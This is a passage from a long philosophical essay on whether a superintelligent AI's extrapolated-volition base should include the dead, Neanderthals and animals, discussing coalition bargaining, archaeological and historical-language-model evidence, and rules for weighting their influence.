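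The coalition view has trouble with uncontacted tribes. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island are not going to obstruct anybody's AI project, so a strict reading would exclude them. A defender can answer that once a coalition starts excluding people, its weaker members will wonder whether they are next, and that including a few hundred islanders is an easy way to reassure them. The same reasoning gives some support for including the recently dead, since everyone expects to die, but almost none for including Neanderthals, since excluding them won't make anyone alive fear being next.

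Another commenter in the thread doubted that equal weight for everyone was realistic, knowing of no negotiation that had ended that way, and expected a handful of powerful people to improvise a division. Habryka answered that simple rules are easier to check in an AI's instructions, and that a complicated deal would tempt people to race for control of the AI. If the sceptic is right, the living base loses much of its advantage, since its simplicity won't get it adopted. But a wider base would have even less chance, because heads of state who won't share power with eight billion living people are unlikely to share it with the dead.

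One participant warned that if every group refuses to join until it gets its way, there will be no agreement, and the strong will do as they like to the weak. Vegans might insist on including animals, ancestor worshippers their great-great-grandfathers, and others trees, God or future generations. The warning applies directly to demands to include the dead.

This is a good reason not to make including the Neanderthals a condition of joining. It is a weak reason not to argue for them, because someone can argue for a wider base and still accept the living base if others refuse. The same reason could also favor including the dead. On the coalition view, they have as much bargaining power as the living are willing to use on their behalf, so if hundreds of millions of people refused to join a scheme that ignored their ancestors, leaving the ancestors out would prevent agreement.

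The commenter below the Arbital article who mentions equal weight for all humans who have ever lived also lists four other schemes: equal weight for everyone now living, equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight according to present influence, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these stands out so much that nobody could argue for another. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter adds, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight would give nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator a reason to defect, because it would take away most of their influence.

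"Everyone who has ever lived" is as simple to state as "everyone now alive", but much harder to apply. Living humans are easy to tell from living chimpanzees only because everything in between is dead. If the dead can be included, someone has to decide where among 250,000 generations of ancestors humanity began. This seems to me a better argument for including only the living than the Schelling point alone, because it explains why people would converge on that choice. It doesn't count against including everyone who has been alive at any point since 2004, because that boundary is also clear.

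### An argument made for animals

Adrià Rodriguez Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* makes the most developed case against relying on the goodwill of those in the base. Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection, the men might care about women as much as about themselves, but hardly anyone would take that chance if they could simply extrapolate women as well. Animals and future digital minds face the same kind of risk under standard CEV. He thinks their risk is greater, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how much they will harm animals for a slight benefit.

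He proposes that the AI extrapolate every sentient being that exists at a given moment, and add new ones as they come to exist. He decided against extrapolating all the beings the AI expects to exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and devote itself to satisfying them. Under his rule, the beings already in the base decide which new ones to create, knowing that the newcomers will be added to it.

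Moret's main fear is suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if people filled other planets with wild animals or ran enormous numbers of simulated minds. Under standard CEV, only human concern for the victims could prevent this. His proposal would also count the victims' own volitions as soon as they existed, including the desire for their agony to stop, and few desires are as strong.

Most of this argument fails for the dead. Moret limits his base to beings the AI can still affect, by which he means present and future ones. The AI that extrapolates only men is alarming because women would have to live under it, but nothing an AI does can make a woman who died 42,000 years ago suffer.

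Someone who accepts posthumous interests could say that the AI affects the Neanderthal, since it could still thwart her wishes. They could then apply Moret's rule that a being should be included if it has a non-negligible chance of mattering. But the rule is persuasive for animals partly because the AI could harm them so badly. The worst it can do to the Neanderthal is thwart her wishes, so a small chance that she has interests at stake is a much weaker reason to include her.

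The one exception comes from Moret's worry that an AI might simulate human history in such detail that the simulated people could feel pain. A simulated Neanderthal would then be a sentient being living in the present, and he would extrapolate her volition like any other's. She would be included because of what could happen to her in the simulation, whether or not she was the same person as the Neanderthal she was modeled on.

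In one respect his scheme is less favorable to the dead than the living base, which could keep its members after they die. If his base only ever includes those who exist at the time, everybody leaves it at death, which fits Jefferson's view that the earth belongs to the living.

Two of Moret's replies to Yudkowsky apply better here. The first is that simplicity has no moral value in itself, because extrapolating a single person would be simpler than extrapolating humanity, and doing nothing would be simpler still. The second is that what seems jerkish can be a poor guide to whom to include. Not long ago, people in power could have left out many powerless humans without feeling like jerks, and Moret would have wanted them to consider the moral reasons and ignore how it felt. Arbital's claim that ignoring the dead seems less jerkish than ignoring the living is open to the same doubt. But the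 feeling may reflect a real difference, since the living can suffer from being ignored.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try his proposal. People who prefer standard CEV might react so badly that animals ended up worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might also create a great many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. Including the dead could provoke a backlash too, so anyone campaigning for a wider base would have to consider whether including the Neanderthals made it harder to include animals.

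### Whether the living could correct a mistake

The living can correct only mistakes that they would recognise. The extrapolated living will include the Neanderthals if they would regret leaving them out, but if they don't care, the Neanderthals will stay excluded and the AI will not detect any error.

Arbital's answer, given about mammals, is that if nearly all of us would still decline to include them after thinking it over, then including them wasn't right in the first place. This comes from Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, in which "right" means roughly what a person would want after ideal reflection. Anyone who thinks a whole community could reflect perfectly and still be unjust to outsiders can't rely on this answer. It also doesn't show that the living are the right group to ask, since a wider group would approve of its own conclusions too.

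The voting threshold also matters. Arbital says that a supermajority could bring in Szilard. Suppose that means two thirds, that the dead would have a fifth of the total influence if included from the start, and that all of them would want to stay. If the AI starts with only the living, the dead are added when at least 67% of the living favour it. If it starts with both groups, removing the dead takes two thirds of the total influence, so at least 83% of the living must want them removed. When between about 17% and 67% of the living favour including the dead, the outcome depends on who was included at the start.

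If the dead had more than a third of the influence, the living could not expel them even by a unanimous vote. These figures are invented, and the dead might not vote as a bloc. Jefferson, for example, would presumably vote to exclude the dead. But the example shows that "we can always fix it later" is true only when the living nearly all agree, and that programmers who say it are also choosing a default.

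Either start can go wrong, but if the builders wrongly leave the dead out, the dead lose very little by waiting, provided that the AI does nothing irreversible in the meantime. Unlike a pig in a factory farm, a dead Neanderthal doesn't suffer while people decide whether to include her. A place in the extrapolation base after 200 years would be worth nearly as much to her as a place on the first day.

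That is a big proviso, because a superintelligence might make its most important decisions early. Builders could reduce the risk with little effort by telling the AI to leave old graves alone and preserve any surviving evidence of the dead until the living have decided. This would not protect every wish the dead might have about the future, since nobody yet knows what those wishes are.

If the builders wrongly include the dead, living people bear the harm. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023 shows how bad this could be. It discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that the represented parties bargain, with a lottery to make one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem that arises if 1% of the population sincerely wants to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Even if every other dictator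 would create Heaven, everyone else values the lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the entire future in exchange for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

The problem also arises with living people, so it isn't an objection specific to including the dead. But each group added to the base brings some chance of including members who want others to suffer, and many people in the past looked forward to the eternal torment of their enemies. Perhaps they would give up that hope if they knew more, but nobody can promise that all of them would.

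*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests a safeguard. The AI would count a preference about a particular person only if the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. This would exclude a dead conqueror's wish to enslave his enemies' descendants. The Neanderthal's wish for people to leave her child's grave alone would probably count, because it shows concern for the child. An inquisitor's wish to convert the heretics is harder to judge, since he may sincerely have believed that conversion was for their own good.

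Arbital also describes a procedure that could make direct inclusion safer, though it was designed for a different problem, which is that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish and would happily create artificial people to own as slaves. The AI would extrapolate everyone, and then the extrapolated volitions of those who contributed to the project would accept or reject the whole result without amending it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely.

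The article asks why programmers shouldn't use the same check to first try a base that includes animals. Its only answer is that animals aren't part of the political agreement. Programmers could do the same for the dead by extrapolating the living and the dead together, letting the living accept or reject the outcome, and falling back on a base of only the living if they reject it.

This is more generous than indirect inclusion, although the living would have the last word. Under Arbital's proposal, the voters would judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, and the procedure would delete any thought that the next option might suit them better. The living could not exclude the dead merely to get a larger share for themselves. But the starting procedure would be more complicated, which would make it harder for people to agree on and give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

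This comparison assumes an AI that keeps working out what people would want. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that developers are doing something closer to writing a list of virtues for the AI to uphold, which is nothing like CEV and would lock values in even if the method worked. Such an AI might never reconsider whom it had left out, so the argument for trusting the living to correct mistakes would not apply.

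### How the living treat their dead

Leaving the choice to the living is more attractive if they already care about the dead, and many of them do. In 2024, the Pew Research Center published a survey showing that offerings of food or drink to ancestors are common in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, even among people who say they have no religion.

People mostly make these offerings to their own families. A custom of feeding one's grandparents doesn't provide for a man who died childless, or for a Neanderthal. But during the Chinese Ghost Festival, in the seventh lunar month, families also put out food for wandering ghosts who have no descendants to feed them. Some do it out of pity, and others because neglected ghosts are supposed to cause trouble. The custom is at least an example of ordinary people deliberately providing for those whose lines ended.

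People can also care about those who died thousands of years ago. In 1996, two men found a skeleton about 8,500 years old beside the Columbia River, near Kennewick in Washington State. Native American tribes of the region regarded him as an ancestor and asked to bury him, though nobody knew his name or what language he spoke. A group of scientists sued for the right to study him. Tests of his DNA later supported a link with living Native Americans, and the tribes buried him in 2017. However, the tribes' claim rested on kinship, and nobody has made a comparable claim for Neanderthal bones, though many of us have Neanderthal ancestors.

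None of this shows that the living would give the dead a vote. A woman who leaves rice for her dead grandfather may never have thought of letting him decide how she votes or whom she marries. Her offerings are much closer to indirect inclusion.

What people do now is also an unreliable guide to what they would want after extrapolation. Someone who leaves food for her dead grandfather because she believes his spirit is hungry would lose her reason to do so if the AI told her, correctly, that there were no spirits, but someone who does it out of gratitude would have no reason to stop. Surveys of religious practice can't easily separate these motives, and many people probably have both. CEV might therefore make the living less attentive to the dead than they are today. It might equally make them more attentive, since few people have ever thought about the Neanderthals.

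### Treating the dead as we hope others will treat us

Partridge's defence of wills also gives the living a selfish reason to honour the dead. Children who see their parents carry out their grandparents' wishes learn to carry out their parents' wishes in turn.

A superintelligent AI would weaken this arrangement. Starting it may be the last big decision of this kind, and the people in the base can protect their wishes directly. So they don't need to set an example for their successors, unless the AI later switches to a procedure that drops members when they die. People who expect to die before the AI starts can argue for a rule of honouring the dead, but others will decide whether to keep it.

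The argument might work even if our choice sets no example. If later people will reason much as we do, our decision to honour the dead is some evidence that they will honour us, even if they never hear what we decided. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act, since our choice doesn't cause theirs. In any case, the evidence is weak, because successors with far more knowledge and a superintelligence to advise them may not reason much like us.

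If reciprocity gives us a reason to count the dead, it covers more of them than family loyalty does. In Chang's model, about one person in five ends up with no living descendants, and someone with two healthy children today can't be sure she won't be among them. So a cautious person would prefer her successors to honour everyone who has lived, not just their own ancestors. Those successors may not even be human. If Hanson is right that our descendants will be very different from us, biologically or otherwise, we may one day be to them roughly what the Neanderthals are to us.

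Most of us would want such successors to remember us accurately, look after some of what we made, and go on being kind to one another. We might hope they would ask what we would have thought before doing something terrible. Few of us would expect a vote on how they ran their affairs 40,000 years from now, and it is hard to claim more for the Neanderthals than we would ask for ourselves.

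## Working out what they would have wanted

Acting on what the Neanderthals would have thought requires reconstructing it from what they left behind. Direct inclusion needs this reconstruction, and so does indirect inclusion if living people want to honour the Neanderthals' hopes as well as treat their remains kindly.

Yudkowsky planned to use "a detailed model of each individual mind". Ideally, the model would show what the person would want after thinking for a year or growing up for another fifty, though in practice the AI would only approximate this. For a living person, the AI could start from the brain. The brains of nearly all dead people have decayed, so the AI would have to infer their minds from other evidence.

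Most losing lineages left only bones and tools, though some also left DNA. A genome may help predict a woman's height and perhaps a little of her temperament, but identical twins can still vote for different parties. Writing began only about 5,000 years ago, and for most of that time few people could write. The historian William Harris estimated that at least nine in ten people in the Roman Empire were illiterate. The childless Roman might have a tombstone with a few words on it, and the farmer probably left no words.

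The AI could fall back on averages. Yudkowsky wrote that it would extrapolate a whole population, and that even crude modelling from very little information might get some things right. Suppose it concludes that each of 10,000 Roman farmers had a 60% chance of favouring some law on reflection. It can't tell which ones would, but if their opinions are independent, errors about individuals mostly cancel out, and there is about a 95% chance that between 5,900 and 6,100 of them favour it.

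Errors about Roman farmers in general do not average out. If the AI has misunderstood how they saw the law, and the true chance was 30%, it will be wrong by about 3,000 farmers, and adding more farmers won't make its estimate more accurate. Nearly all the uncertainty about Neanderthals concerns what they were like in general. Yudkowsky's *spread* includes whatever the AI cannot work out, so Neanderthals' volitions would have a lot of spread.

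### Graves and injuries

The best evidence of what Neanderthals cared about comes from how they treated their dead and disabled. At Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, archaeologists found the remains of at least five Neanderthals, including an infant, from 70,000 to 75,000 years ago in a space about 1.5 metres long, one metre wide and one metre deep. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) argues that other Neanderthals put them there deliberately, on several occasions. Sediment separates some of the bodies, so they did not all die together, and the climate was mild, so they are unlikely to have frozen while sheltering behind the boulder beside them. Most of the bodies had not fully decomposed when the next was added, so the people who brought it may well have remembered the earlier dead.

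Ralph Solecki, who first excavated the cave, went further and thought mourners had laid flowers on one of the bodies. Pomeroy and colleagues say this theory has not held up under further scrutiny. They think people who kept using such a small spot must have attached some meaning to it, but acknowledge that emotional attachment, practicality and symbolism are hard to tell apart. Some archaeologists still dispute particular Neanderthal burials at other sites.

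If Pomeroy and colleagues are right, these Neanderthals cared where their dead lay. But some later burials at Shanidar disturbed earlier ones, so we can't infer that a Neanderthal mother would have wanted everyone to leave her child's grave alone. Groups also treated their dead differently. Balzeau, Turq and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pluridisciplinary evidence for burial for the La Ferrassie 8 Neandertal child* that a child was buried in France, but other Neanderthals ate their dead.

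One of the Shanidar adults has a round hole about 15 mm wide in the shoulder blade, probably from a wooden spear that entered the chest from the front. Nobody can tell whether the wound came from an attack or a hunting accident, and even a clear case of murder would not show whether the killer's group approved.

The evidence on care is similar. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a fragment of a child's skull from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The inner ear has several malformations that, as far as the researchers could establish, occur together only in Down syndrome. The child would have had severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo, yet lived to at least six. The researchers argue that the mother could hardly have cared for the child alone, and that whoever helped her could not have expected the child to help them in return.

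The fragment came from a disturbed, undated layer that also held some later tools, so the team had to establish that the child was a Neanderthal. A statistical comparison of the ear canals put the probability at 94%. Other researchers have argued that nobody can rigorously infer care from damaged bones. Even if the group did look after the child, this might not tell us much about the group's considered values. A wild chimpanzee with a similar condition lived for 23 months because her mother and older sister looked after her, and chimpanzees may have no considered values of the kind that CEV needs.

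Selection also skews the evidence, because care for a disabled child who lived for six years is much easier to recognise than neglect of a newborn whom the group abandoned. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* cites the archaeologist Lorna Tilley, who collected 38 cases of probable care dating from 1.77 million years ago to the seventeenth century. These cases show that care is very old, but not how often people refused it.

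The evidence is weaker still for *Homo naledi*. *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* argues that the species buried its dead in a cave. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* supports some deliberate treatment of the dead but acknowledges substantive criticism of the burial claim. Critics ask, for example, whether *Homo naledi* had artificial light in the cave. There are signs of fire there, but nobody has dated them yet.

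Researchers may also project their hopes and fears about themselves onto extinct people. In *The dialectic Neanderthal*, Hussain (2025) notes that scholars who once explained the Neanderthals' extinction by our superior culture have lately begun to call *Homo sapiens* an invasive species, which makes it tempting to treat Neanderthals as stewards of nature. He also stresses that nobody can observe a capacity directly. An AI that learned about Neanderthals from human scholarship would learn these habits too. It might conclude that Neanderthals had brutish desires or that they wanted to protect nature, depending on when the sources it trusted were written.

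### Models trained on old writing

Researchers can attempt more with people who left writing. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and can then answer questions in the manner of the people who wrote it. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training such models on the writing of past societies so that psychologists could question "faux individuals" (quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*). Varnum told Scientific American that simulated participants from ChatGPT had already reproduced the results of 70 large survey experiments on modern people, with a correlation of about 0.9. Researchers could check those results against living people, but they can't survey people from past societies.

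Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1850 does not work well. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains that a model trained on modern text has learned how history turned out, and that no instruction can fully remove that knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in period style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

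Several teams have trained models from scratch only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840.

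Even then, later knowledge is hard to keep out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936. For their own model, TypewriterLM, they removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books, and trained it to answer questions only in words from documents written before 1913. They then measured the probability that several models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off dates than to earlier ones, while a modern model showed much less difference. This is good evidence that the cut-off mostly worked, but a model can lack knowledge of later events without thinking like someone from the period.

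Few people can judge whether a model imitates people from the past accurately. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and found that it would explain a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They also asked two humanities scholars to tell its prose from real Victorian prose, and each mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine writing. If scholars often mistake real Victorian prose for a machine's, their approval of an imitation is weak evidence that it is accurate.

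The main problem for the extrapolation base is that poor and conquered people did little of the writing. About 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from a collection of Harvard Library books. Only 0.07% comes from trial records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and pickpockets gave evidence. Art has a similar bias, because for centuries most painters worked for people with money. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes research that uses the emotions in roughly 80,000 paintings as evidence of how societies changed. Conquered peoples are represented even less well than the poor, because much of the writing about them is by their conquerors. If a model trained on colonial archives simulated a displaced farmer, the result might be fluent but express mostly a colonial official's opinions.

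These models could help test extrapolation itself, because historians know how opinion changed after 1913. Researchers could give a 1913 model the facts and arguments that people met over the next thirty years, and see whether its answers moved towards those of a model with a 1946 cut-off. If they did, that would be some evidence that asking what people would want if they "knew more" can recover a change in values. If they didn't, the model might just be too crude. Researchers can't run a similar test for the Neanderthals.

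### How far to improve someone

Even with a perfect model of a dead woman's mind, the AI would have to decide how far to improve it. Philosophers met this problem in theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser of this kind could have all the relevant information, because some lives can be appreciated only from the inside. An adviser who knows other ways of life cannot know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known another. She could live one life, forget it, live the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is not clear that she would then judge the lives well, or even stay sane.

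Sobel also worried that the adviser might come to see the original person's condition as we would see severe brain damage, and want that person dead. A reader's comment on Arbital's article suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This helps with the Roman, who could have learned most of what we know, but it may not help with a Neanderthal, since nobody knows what she could have learned.

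In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned whether an idealized version of a person has authority over the actual person. Suppose a timid woman hears about the life of an explorer and notices only the dangers. Someone bolder would appreciate its attractions, but that person's enthusiasm doesn't give the timid woman a reason to go exploring. If the AI keeps her character, her timidity distorts how she responds to the information, but if the AI changes her character, she can ask why she should listen to the changed version.

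Yudkowsky's answer is to improve people in stages, with each stage judged by the one before, and to track how far each stage has moved from the original person. He also thought that a friend should never extrapolate you past the point where you would readily agree. If you have heard the argument and still disagree, "that settles it". He allowed an AI to go further, but a Neanderthal, unlike a living person, cannot object to what an AI does in her name.

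The clause "more the people we wished we were" is also hard to apply, because people's ideals differ. Improving Fred by his own standard would make him gentler, since he hopes one day to hate nobody, but it would make a Spartan harsher if he had wished to feel less pity, as some might have. Yudkowsky guessed that the wish to be kinder is common to all cultures, but he called his argument for this "worthless reasoning", partly because history books seldom record ordinary people.

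### Growing up together with strangers

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, partly because he hoped it would make them nicer. People alive today already influence one another, so having "grown up farther together" would extend that process. But a Neanderthal and a Roman who lived 40,000 years apart could never have met, so somebody has to decide whose company each of them would have grown up in.

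If twenty Neanderthals score a proposal 0 and 980 living people score it 100, the average is 98. If everyone then moves halfway towards the average in each round of discussion, the Neanderthals are at 49 after one round and within a tenth of a point of 98 after ten. The average never changes, but the twenty Neanderthals who firmly objected now favour the proposal. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a small group's influence comes mainly from firm shared objections, so growing up alongside living people could remove most of the Neanderthals' influence.

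Real discussion doesn't follow this formula, and sometimes the minority persuades the majority. Still, the farmer's grandchildren grew up together with the conquerors and ended up speaking their language. If the extrapolation repeats this, the farmer may lose his way of life a second time, even though the procedure was supposed to give him a say.

The AI could instead let each people develop separately and combine the results afterwards. This preserves their differences, but also prejudices that would have softened if they had met. A compromise would be to extrapolate them separately and together, and trust only the conclusions that come out the same.

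### Those who died as babies

Many of the dead never had views of any kind because they died as infants. In 2013, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected death rates from hunter-gatherer and historical societies and found that about a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. If roughly 100 billion people have ever been born, those who died in their first year could outnumber everyone now alive by about three to one.

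Yudkowsky used infants to argue against giving every individual their own wish. He wrote that a six-month-old does not want to become an adult human, and that this plan comes only from the child's genes and parents. If an AI extrapolated only the infant's own mind, it might produce a "super-infant", far more capable but without ordinary human concerns. He thought this would take philosophy too far, and wanted humanity as a whole to decide how infants develop. He speculated that humanity might require every mind to reach some acceptable starting point first, so that a six-year-old, for example, would have to reach eighteen before deciding how to develop further.

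The AI can wait for a living infant to grow up, but it would have to choose an upbringing for the infant in the Shanidar group, who died before having one. The child might have come to value courage in the hunt if raised by the people who laid the body in the cave, or wanted to be a dentist if raised in modern Baghdad. The infant who died had neither preference, so by choosing the upbringing, the AI would in effect choose the infant's vote.

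This seems a good reason to leave dead infants out of the base, even for someone who would include dead adults. It also applies in part to dead children of three or four, who had strong wishes but hardly any about how other people should live. It doesn't apply to living infants, whom Arbital includes, because their upbringing will actually happen.

### Whether the model would be a person

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI could model someone only by simulating them in such detail that the simulation was a person. He replied that we can imagine other people without creating them, and that a forecast about humanity as a whole may not need much detail about any individual. But he admitted that a ban on conscious simulations could limit how well the AI predicts individuals, bias its results, or prevent it from working out some things at all, such as what people would think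 about conscious simulations. He left the problem open and told readers to ask him about it again in a year.

This problem is worse with the dead. When the AI has little evidence about a woman, it may have to simulate thousands of possible lives to see which fit her bones and tools. If each simulation is detailed enough to be conscious, the AI creates thousands of people who grieve and die, all to learn what she would have wanted. Working out what a dead infant would have wanted could mean simulating an entire childhood. To avoid this, builders would have to accept cruder models of the dead than of the living, whose brains the AI can examine directly.

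### Whether their answer would differ from ours

This work is worthwhile only if including the dead would change the result. Many people would expect it to make the result worse. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and telling it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky believed that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the past few thousand years, and he did not want the horrified Americans of 1800 in his example to have a veto over what followed. On this view, adding the dead to the base would undo some of that progress.

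But CEV would extrapolate the Greeks' volitions rather than act on their values as they stood. Arbital argues that even the Greeks could have avoided ruining the future by telling the AI to do this. If they had previewed the outcome, they might have been appalled to find no glorious deaths. Yudkowsky expected that something in our own far future would horrify us too, however good that future was.

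This leads to a dilemma for anyone who fears the influence of the dead. Suppose our values and the Greeks' start 100 points apart on some issue. If extrapolation removes 99% of the gap, one point is left, and including the Greeks does little harm or good. If it removes only half, 50 points are left, and including them matters a great deal. But then our own extrapolated volition also depends heavily on where we start, and people who start from the values of the year 2500 may end up as far from us as we are from the Greeks.

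A defender of the living base can accept this and reply that we have read Greek philosophy while the Greeks never read ours, so we have already made some of the progress that the AI would have to simulate for them. This is better than just claiming a better starting point, which the Greeks would also have claimed. The reply is plausible for traditions that came down to us, but it doesn't apply to the Neanderthals, or to a people whose conquerors burned their books, because we never heard their arguments.

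Actual changes of opinion show how hard it is to tell which side of the dilemma applies. According to Gallup, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. If people changed their minds because they learned more and met one another, extrapolation might well have led the Americans of 1958 to approve too. But nearly all the adults of 1958 had died by 2021. To the extent that opinion changed because children grew up with different views from their parents, the figures don't show that the parents would ever have changed their minds.

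Arbital compares moral disagreement to a disagreement between two physicists about the mass of the electron, where both agree on how to measure it. The physicists can expect to converge because the electron has only one mass. But the article says it is unlikely that people's moral questions are all the same in this way. Its account therefore leaves room for differences that no amount of reflection would remove.

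The best evidence that people start out with similar values is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid.

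This agreement is impressive, but it covers very general values. A slave-owning Greek and an abolitionist could both have endorsed all seven. They disagreed about who belonged to the group and whose property claims deserved respect, and we differ from the people of 1800 on the same kinds of question. Curry and his colleagues also looked only for judgements about cooperation, so they could not have found deep disagreements about sex, purity or the gods. They studied societies that ethnographers had been able to describe, so their findings provide little direct evidence about those that vanished long before.

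Curry argues that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of living together. If so, Neanderthals should have had some version of our values, since they also lived in groups, hunted together and raised children. The evidence from Shanidar and Cova Negra fits this. Neanderthals would then be less alien than their separate history suggests. But they might have ranked these values differently, with loyalty to a band of twenty far above fairness to strangers, and we can't infer a ranking from bones.

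On present evidence, an AI would have to fill in most of a Neanderthal's values from ours. Her extrapolated volition would then largely agree with ours because it started from ours, and counting her vote would count our opinion twice. To avoid this, the AI could report how much of each volition came from evidence about that person or their people and how much it had filled in. The share based on evidence would be fairly high for a Roman senator whose letters survive, much lower for the childless Roman, and lowest for the Neanderthal.

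## How much weight to give them

Once the AI has estimated the Neanderthal's volition, the builders need a rule for how much it counts. This rule can matter more than whether she is in the base. If more than a hundred billion people had equal shares, she and her whole species would have almost no influence. If each kind of human got an equal share instead, Neanderthals and one other kind that agreed with them could overrule everyone alive.

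To compare the rules, suppose the AI is considering whether to end ageing, Yudkowsky's example of a background rule of life that he would have liked to see reversed. Suppose also that on reflection 70% of the living and 40% of the dead would favour ending it. Both percentages are invented, and CEV is not a simple majority vote, but counting votes is the clearest way to show what each rule does. If the dead have a fraction *s* of the total influence, support for the policy is 70% − 30% × *s*, which is a majority if *s* is less than two thirds.

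### Counting heads

The simplest rule gives each person a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people in the base. If the base includes everyone who has ever lived, the living would have about 7% of the influence. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation in Washington, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. A Scientific American article of the same name puts the living at 8.2 billion, which leaves about 109 billion dead. If 70% of the living and 40% of the dead supported ending ageing, total support would be 0.07 × 70% + 0.93 × 40%, or about 42%, and the policy would fail.

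Population data are missing for more than 99% of the time humans have existed. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BC, assumes steady growth between a few later dates, and assumes 80 births a year for every thousand people until AD 1. That is about twice the highest rates today, but life expectancy at birth may have been only about ten years, and the species would have died out with fewer births. PRB thinks its total is more likely too low than too high.

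An error in this total would hardly affect the vote. Doubling the number of dead lowers support only from 42% to 41%, because the dead already have nearly all the influence. An error about what the dead want matters far more. If 49% of them, rather than 40%, favoured ending ageing, the policy would pass. So under this rule, a nine-point error in the AI's guess about the views of the dead could decide the outcome for the living, and most of the dead left no record of their opinions.

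The case for the rule is that it ignores when people died, as Chesterton thought we should, and doesn't require anyone to decide whose opinion is worth more. But it would give Neanderthals surprisingly little influence. PRB counts only modern *Homo sapiens*, and there is no reliable headcount for any extinct human relative. As a very rough guess, if 10,000 Neanderthals were alive at any time for 360,000 years and had children at PRB's early rate, about 290 million were ever born, which would give them about 0.25% of the influence. Hunter-gatherers of our own species would not have much either, since fewer than 8% of PRB's births came before 8000 BC, and most of the influence would go to farmers and their children.

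Many more people lost in the genealogical sense. If half of the dead never grew up, and a fifth of those who did left no lasting line of descendants, as in Chang's model, then about 65 billion people have no living descendants. About 54 billion of them died as children, many too young to have views to extrapolate. If the builders add to the living only the 11 billion who reached adulthood, like the childless Roman, the dead have 57% of the influence and ending ageing passes with 53%.

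Strength of preference can also change the result. Suppose the AI counts all 117 billion people and multiplies each vote by how much the voter cares. The living might well care more than the dead, since they are the ones who will or won't grow old. If each living person cares seven times as much as each dead person, the policy passes with a little over 50%. But the AI would need some way to compare the feelings of a living woman with those of a Roman farmer, and an error in that comparison could decide the result as easily as an error about the farmer's opinion.

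### Counting lineages

Someone who thinks 117 billion *Homo sapiens* should not outweigh 290 million Neanderthals could give every lineage the same total weight. With *K* lineages, each member of a lineage of *n* people would get a weight of 1/(*K* × *n*). The United States Senate similarly gives Wyoming and California two seats each. The rule makes most sense if the aim is to hear from minds that developed separately, because a small lineage may then have as much to add as a large one.

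If the lineages are living humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans, each gets a third of the influence, so the extinct groups together have two thirds. Suppose 40% of each extinct group would favour ending ageing (another invented figure). Overall support is then 50%. If a biologist then persuades the builders to treat eastern and western Neanderthals as separate lineages, the share of the living falls to a quarter, support falls to 47.5%, and the policy fails, even though the base contains the same people with the same views.

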